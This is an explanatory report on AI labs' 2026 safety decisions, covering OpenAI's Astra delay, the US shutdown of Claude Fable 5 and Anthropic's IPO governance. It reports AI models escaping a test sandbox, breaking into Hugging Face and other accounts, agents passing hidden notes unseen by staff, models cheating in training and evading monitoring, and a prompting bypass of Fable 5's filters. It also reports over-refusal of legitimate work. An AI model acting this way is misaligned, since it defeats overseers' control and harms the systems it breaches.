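OpenAI's delay followed a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment's software.

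OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. It later added that the models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts at other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. OpenAI staff said at a conference in August that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without employees knowing.

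OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. No public evidence shows that competition was the reason, but the company's later decisions show that closer supervision slows research. Immediately after the breach, it accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity".

The breach also showed that safeguards can make a product less useful. Hugging Face first tried to investigate it with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help with what looked like hacking, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. A developer that makes its model more cautious can therefore lose legitimate customers.

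### Astra from August to September

Astra had no part in the breach, but it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already preparing it for release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Halted some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Described the two-week halt and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
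| 28 August | Restarted that run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations and promised wider access within days |

For hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached its preliminary finding. It told the White House that it would delay the release, and halted any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

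The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back slowed the next model more than the one customers were waiting for.

OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in its security programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the staged release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but most of OpenAI's paying customers had to wait only days, while Anthropic's had waited nine weeks.

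### What the delay cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The roughly 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing used to run a model, and it also makes up a large part of reinforcement learning. If monitored inference took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to its computing bill. This expense would last as long as the monitoring, so over time it could easily exceed the cost of the delay.

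According to experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), investigating the breach probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That is one to three hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

Lost sales were probably a larger cost. OpenAI was earning about $109 million a day. If Astra would have raised that by 5% (a made-up figure for illustration), the 27-day delay cost about $147 million. The company could afford this, but its leaders may have worried more about losing customers to a rival. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out.

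Customers were also affected. OpenAI warned them that Astra's monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI says it followed its safety framework. The framework required stronger safeguards once a model might be Critical, and the company delayed Astra while it built them. It announced the finding quickly and chose the stricter rating, although both steps invited scrutiny. This is the first time OpenAI is known to have slowed development for safety reasons, and its actions suggest that it was not set on ignoring its framework.

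The framework explains only part of the delay, and the breach, an accident that publicly embarrassed OpenAI, seems to have mattered at least as much. The two-week halt began after the breach but before OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, however, a spokesperson said that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety.

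OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, although Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had both run short of testing time. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It still released Astra with monitoring as one of the main protections.

The 27 days between the first announcement and the release do not measure the delay, because OpenAI never published the original release date. Its spokesperson would say only that Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that what matters is whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

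The effect of the extra weeks is hard to judge from OpenAI's test results, because they compare Astra with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than with Astra before the delay. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, which tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI credits much of the improvement to research that began long before the delay. The changes to its training and testing environments are better evidence that OpenAI used the time, because it designed and installed many of them during those weeks.

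OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The Trump administration was setting up a voluntary review of new models, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI was also expected to sell shares to the public, and a second breach could have frightened investors.

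These pressures make the delay weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety before profit, though they don't make it insincere. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm stops rushing once its own loss from a failure is large enough. The breach greatly increased what OpenAI stood to lose from another failure, so even a company that cared only about profit might have waited. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is more impressive because it came before any comparable public accident and no rule required it.

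### Anthropic's case against a pause

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. When OpenAI described its own halt four days later, Anthropic appeared to be carrying on despite its more cautious reputation.

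The contrast was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had also halted its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had entered real computer systems without permission during security tests, in three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July and another that the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The halt was probably under way when the risk report came out. A partial halt does not strictly contradict the claim that no general pause was necessary, but it suggests that Anthropic's existing safeguards were less sufficient than the claim implied.

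Anthropic had also slowed parts of its business in the spring. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it repaired faults that taught models to cheat. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This was a commercial sacrifice during a boom, but it also served Anthropic's own interests, because better security protects customers' data and the model files, which are among the company's most valuable property.

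The risk report also mentioned an unreleased model, Model 2, that was better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to sell it, but told Axios it was one of many exploratory versions never meant for release, so withholding it is not evidence of restraint. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily, including for programming and generating data. They had also used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Keeping a model from customers therefore need not slow the race to build its successor, and may give its developer a private advantage.

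### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build ways of slowing frontier development if that became necessary. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept individual companies from slowing down by themselves, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

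The letter's signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it within hours, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who run these companies think competition limits how cautious they can be, but it also gives them a convenient excuse. Within about a month, both companies disclosed that they had slowed some of their work without an agreement, and neither is known to have lost many customers as a result.

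A developer may be able to make a small, temporary halt on its own, even if it can't make a long one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than improvised decisions. A slowdown that outsiders can verify and a government can enforce would remove the incentive to cheat in the two-firm game.

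Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause as early as 4 June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that this came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would let the government block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

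The waiting period is the most interesting of these ideas because it covers a developer's own use of a model. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview from the public for years and still used it to build a successor. Under Amodei's plan, the company would have to wait before using the model this way if it were strong enough to qualify. The rule would be difficult to enforce because a company's internal work is much harder to observe than a product launch. That may be why Amodei also wants evaluators inside companies.

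David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is legitimate, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can, and a compulsory wait for everyone would help the leader keep its lead. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier developers, not small firms, and it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. The charge would be stronger if lawmakers extended the same duties to smaller companies or let the largest ones choose their own evaluators.

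## Claude Fable 5: a leading model switched off for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for all customers worldwide to comply with an order from the US Commerce Department. It restored the model on 1 July. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The shutdown came five months before Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training.

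### The safeguards at release

Anthropic offered one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was released to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored Fable 5's conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

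Anthropic also insisted on keeping Fable 5 customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, so that it could detect misuse and study successful bypasses. No such data was kept for other Claude models in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub (2026) therefore left Fable 5 off by default for business accounts until an administrator accepted the requirement. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", without giving a figure. The policy could plausibly lose customers, because a business that has promised its own clients not to store their data elsewhere could not easily use the model. Anthropic accepted this drawback before its dispute with the government began, which is some evidence that it was willing to lose sales for safety.

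### The order of 12 June

In the week of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model off the market.

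At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government then asked Anthropic to take down both versions of the model, but Anthropic left them running. The two sides disagree about how much warning the government gave. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, and provided no details of the threat.

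The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic needed a licence before making either version available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. Breaking the rule could bring criminal penalties.

Blocking access from other countries would not have satisfied the order, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore barred access for a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, for example, and for many of Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

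The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied normally just before 6:58 pm Pacific time. At 6:59 pm, or 9:59 pm Eastern, the script received an error message advising him to use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model. Anthropic cut off his access four hours and 38 minutes after receiving the letter, so switching off a frontier model worldwide is evidently not a difficult engineering task.

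### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass had uncovered nothing dangerous. On the night of the order, it wrote that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that these flaws were minor and already known. It did not mention the exploit code in that statement. On 30 June it acknowledged the code and published a wider comparison, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

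Anthropic ran these tests itself, but an outsider partly supported its view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security firm, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. She thought the researchers had asked what anyone defending a system would ask, and that a useful model should answer. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not selected at random.

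David Sacks described the finding much more gravely, as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so the others did not pose the same threat. This is a reasonable reply to Anthropic's comparison. The output Amazon's researchers obtained gave attackers little help if weaker models can produce it too, but a determined attacker might have used the same method to get more out of a stronger model than the researchers did.

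Nobody has publicly shown that this happened. Anthropic reported that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Nolan recounted a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not determine what evidence they had. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

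The bypass may have been only part of the reason for the order. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive the earlier Mythos Preview, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. *The Washington Post* reported that this had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration and Anthropic were also still in a legal fight over military uses of the company's models. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

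Anthropic had helped make the alarm credible by spending two months explaining why models of this class were too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*).

### Anthropic's objection to a recall

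Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its objection rested on both the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence.

Scale alone is a poor reason to keep a faulty product on the market, because having more users increases the harm from the fault as much as it increases the inconvenience of a recall. If a flaw harms one user in a million, it harms three people when the product has 3 million users and 300 when it has 300 million.

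Hacking is different, because a few attackers do most of the damage and each needs only one account. The number of ordinary users then affects mainly the cost of withdrawal. If, to use invented numbers, 200 million people each lost one cent's worth of help a day by going back to an older model, withdrawal would cost them $2 million a day. It would be worth it if it prevented more than that in expected damage. That could easily be the case if the bypass gave attackers a real ability to break into banks, but not if it revealed only what weaker models already offer. So scale matters here, but nobody can say whether it is decisive without first judging how dangerous the bypass was.

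The argument from scale would also reward the wrong behaviour, because a company could protect any model from withdrawal by giving it to as many people as possible on the first day. The phrase "deployed to" also probably overstates how widely a three-day-old product had been used. Anthropic did not say in its statement how many people had used Fable 5.

The argument about evidence is much stronger. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It added that every model on the market has narrow bypasses, so developers could release nothing new if one were enough for a recall. The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 supports this argument. In April, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a worse fault by Anthropic's definition, yet the government did not order OpenAI to withdraw the model.

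Anthropic also complained about the legal process, though it did not object to governments having such a power. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible, but noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such use.

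Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more critical. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's files or source code. The Commerce Department also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to every foreign national. It did not explain the military use.

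Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require such a review. Members of Congress had already questioned this new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

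A bad process makes the decision hard for outsiders to check and leaves other developers with little idea of what would trigger another order, but it does not prove that the model was safe.

### Whether commercial pressure explains the refusal

Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The charge concerns the hours before the letter arrived, when Anthropic still had a choice, and it is the one that matters most to the wider dispute about commercial pressure.

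Anthropic had money at stake. It had confidentially filed to sell shares earlier that month, and Fable 5 was its new leading product, at twice the price of Opus 4.8. It could have paused the model for a few days at modest cost, because customers could still use Opus 4.8. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

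However, no internal messages about the refusal are public, and the company's stated reason is credible. It believed the bypass was minor, and later tests supported that belief. A company might reasonably refuse to withdraw a product within 90 minutes over a threat that nobody would describe. The refusal also hurt the business, because it led to a 19-day suspension. Anthropic's leaders may have misjudged how far the government would go, in which case both explanations could be partly right.

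The case therefore shows that a company can switch off a leading model quickly when the law requires it. Whether a developer would do so voluntarily is a separate question, and Anthropic's refusal is at best weak evidence that it would not.

### What customers did without it

Most customers went back to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Anthropic's other models kept running. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot on the day of the suspension but still offered three of the others, and people using Claude through its website could choose another model.

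Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software to find every program that called the model, including those that switched automatically to Anthropic's newest one, and to redirect or disable each one. The law firm warned that a substitute might need its own review, for example if a company had promised customers that it would validate any model it used.

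Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers, complained most forcefully. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that it could never recover the ground it lost in such a fast-moving market. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but it did not sue Anthropic.

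Legion probably exaggerated, since it had used Fable 5 for at most three days and plaintiffs normally have to show irreparable harm to get a court to halt a government order quickly. But its complaint illustrates how a small firm can suffer when it designs its product around the newest model. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had also been using Fable 5 before the shutdown.

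Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing *Forbes*, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. It advised readers to check with Anthropic.

Some customers may have moved to rivals. Anthropic's share of use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies, fell by about three percentage points between the second and fourth weeks of June. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the third week, gained more than that, but it would probably have taken customers from Anthropic anyway. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Chinese companies already made the platform's four most-used models, based on the previous week's use.

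The model's short time on sale probably explains much of the calm. Users had only three days with Fable 5, compared with fifteen months to grow attached to GPT-4o before OpenAI removed it. Suspending Opus 4.8 for 19 days would have been a much harder test, because many businesses had come to rely on it.

### Effects on revenue and use

Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of the sales it lost while Fable 5 was switched off. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have raised that by 5%, the same invented figure used for Astra, the 19 days without it cost Anthropic about $121 million, or roughly 1% of the quarter's revenue.

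Data from business customers show no obvious damage. The payments company Ramp tracks what businesses spend through its cards and accounts. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and 43.8% did in August. This measure would miss a moderate loss, though, because a business that halved its spending would still count as a customer.

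Spending data hint slightly at a dip. In Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on card payments by its own clients, Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July, so it had been behind in June. The suspension covered more than half of June, but one month's figures cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* makes a similar point about Anthropic's overall revenue, and adds that three days of access could not have created enough dependence to affect the total.

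Fable 5's sales after it returned suggest that Anthropic lost less from the withdrawal than the model's leading status would imply. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models in July, more than any other model, although Fable 5 was available all month. Willison (2026), who reproduced the figures in a later post, thought Fable 5's price had made it less popular. Ramp's August update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, called Fable 5's adoption "mediocre". The 30-day data retention and strict filters may also have put customers off, but the figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

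The forecasting company FutureSearch updated its financial predictions for Anthropic on 18 June, while the model was still off. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept FutureSearch's central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by then from about 88% to 78%. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic would now have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic's prospectus did include a warning that similar restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

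### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only (Mayer Brown (2026)). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it (Bove (2026)). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which made sense because the government could check a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

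The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer. Amazon was still working to restore it that week, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

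False alarms matter because harmless requests are far more common than attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers make 10 million programming requests a day, of which 1,000 use the forbidden technique. If the new filter flags 2% of harmless requests and the old one flagged 1%, the new filter interrupts about 100,000 more harmless requests each day to stop at most 1,000 forbidden ones. That may be worthwhile if the forbidden requests are dangerous. If Anthropic was right that any small model could answer them, the new filter added very little protection.

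Users soon complained that the restored model was worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users said it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Businesses also faced new terms. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) noted that standard enterprise accounts included no Fable 5 use without extra credits, and quoted a company founder's advice to write a second model into every contract.

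Individual subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which Anthropic planned to charge them separately for it. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that Anthropic postponed the change to 12 July after subscribers objected. This restriction was Anthropic's own decision, unrelated to the government's order.

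Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials could test each model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and a share of its computing power. The company also promised to report serious bypasses of its safeguards quickly. These promises are formally voluntary. So is the arrangement in a presidential order of 2 June that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route.

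The pressure may already have affected a rival, OpenAI, which released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners in late June and more widely in July. If early review becomes normal for every leading developer, it will delay their releases without putting any one of them at much of a disadvantage.

The last part of the settlement was a proposed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. The government might have scored it differently, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

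The draft that Anthropic described on 30 June did not set a score at which a developer should switch a model off. For the most severe cases, the company promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the danger. A fix may well be enough, but in June the two sides disagreed about what to do before a fix was ready, and the draft left the developer and the government to settle that case by case.

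## Anthropic's share offering and the power to refuse a release

The Commerce Department overruled Anthropic about Fable 5, but governments seldom step in so directly. A company's executives, directors and shareholders normally settle internal disagreements about a release. Since November 2026, Anthropic's shareholders have included the general public. One worry is that investors might now press the company to release a profitable model that safety staff want to hold back.

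Investors could not control releases by voting, because Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 leaves them almost no power. No independent body at Anthropic has a simple veto over a release either.

### The offering

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, a higher price than it had expected, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, as CBS News noted. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion before fees, and it sold further shares privately at the same time. The public offering covered only about 6% of the company.

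### How the votes are divided

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must also weigh both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The difference matters most when the two aims conflict. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed other considerations. Anthropic's board may likewise turn down revenue from a dangerous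 model, but its duty to balance the two aims does not specify how much revenue to give up.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and most of the power lies in two that consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
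| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

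The trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. Shortly before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust chooses four of seven directors. But filling one of the trust's seats requires additional approval, according to Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). If the board still has seven seats, the trust can fill only three of them on its own.

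The founders' share decides the elections for the remaining seats and most other shareholder votes, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The founders vote it as a group, but if most of them cannot agree, it follows the split among Class A votes. Public investors therefore gain real influence only when the founders are divided. A serious argument about safety might well divide them. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the board at a time.

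The trust can also be overruled. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders could do this if the employees joined them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written before the offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and guessed that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The agreement was secret until Anthropic published it with its prospectus.

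Giving employees a say could help or hurt. Many of Anthropic's staff care strongly about safety, and some signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They also own shares and would lose money if a long delay hurt the company. Employees who go to work for a rival lose their Class E voting stock, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A researcher who leaves for a competitor in protest therefore gives up that vote.

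### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has promised customers a new model by the end of the quarter. Its testers find that the model can sometimes evade monitoring, and they want two more months, but the sales staff want to launch on time.

Testers who find a problem can report it but can't stop the launch. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. If they decide to wait, that decision is probably final, and shareholders can't vote to reverse it.

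If they decide to launch, the directors can object. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust. The committee helps to oversee model safety, which is a weaker power than a right to approve each release. To stop the launch against Amodei's wishes, a majority of the whole board would have to instruct him to wait, or replace him.

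That majority could be hard to get. According to loops, the board had six members in early October, because the trust had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The trust had chosen three of them. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and a director chosen by earlier investors. Amodei had the casting vote in a tie, so he and the other two could have approved a launch that all three of the trust's directors opposed. A fourth director chosen by the trust could have prevented that tie. These were the rules before the offering, and the new charter may differ.

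The trustees could then intervene, but only indirectly. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace directors with others who will order a delay. Replacing directors takes time, and a model is harder to stop once customers are using it. The trust's power is therefore better suited to choosing a cautious board in advance than to delaying a release in the week of its launch.

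The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger rivals' models already pose. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto. But management writes the report, so it has some influence over whether the argument seems to rely heavily on rivals. Sharma asks who would make sure the company obtained this approval before it launched.

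Finally, shareholders might sue the directors for failing to balance their duties. Delaware law allows this at a listed public benefit corporation if the shareholders own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so many investors qualify. Winning is much harder, because directors have met their duty if they were properly informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. A board would probably pass this test whether it launched after hearing the testers' concerns or refused to launch and disappointed its investors.

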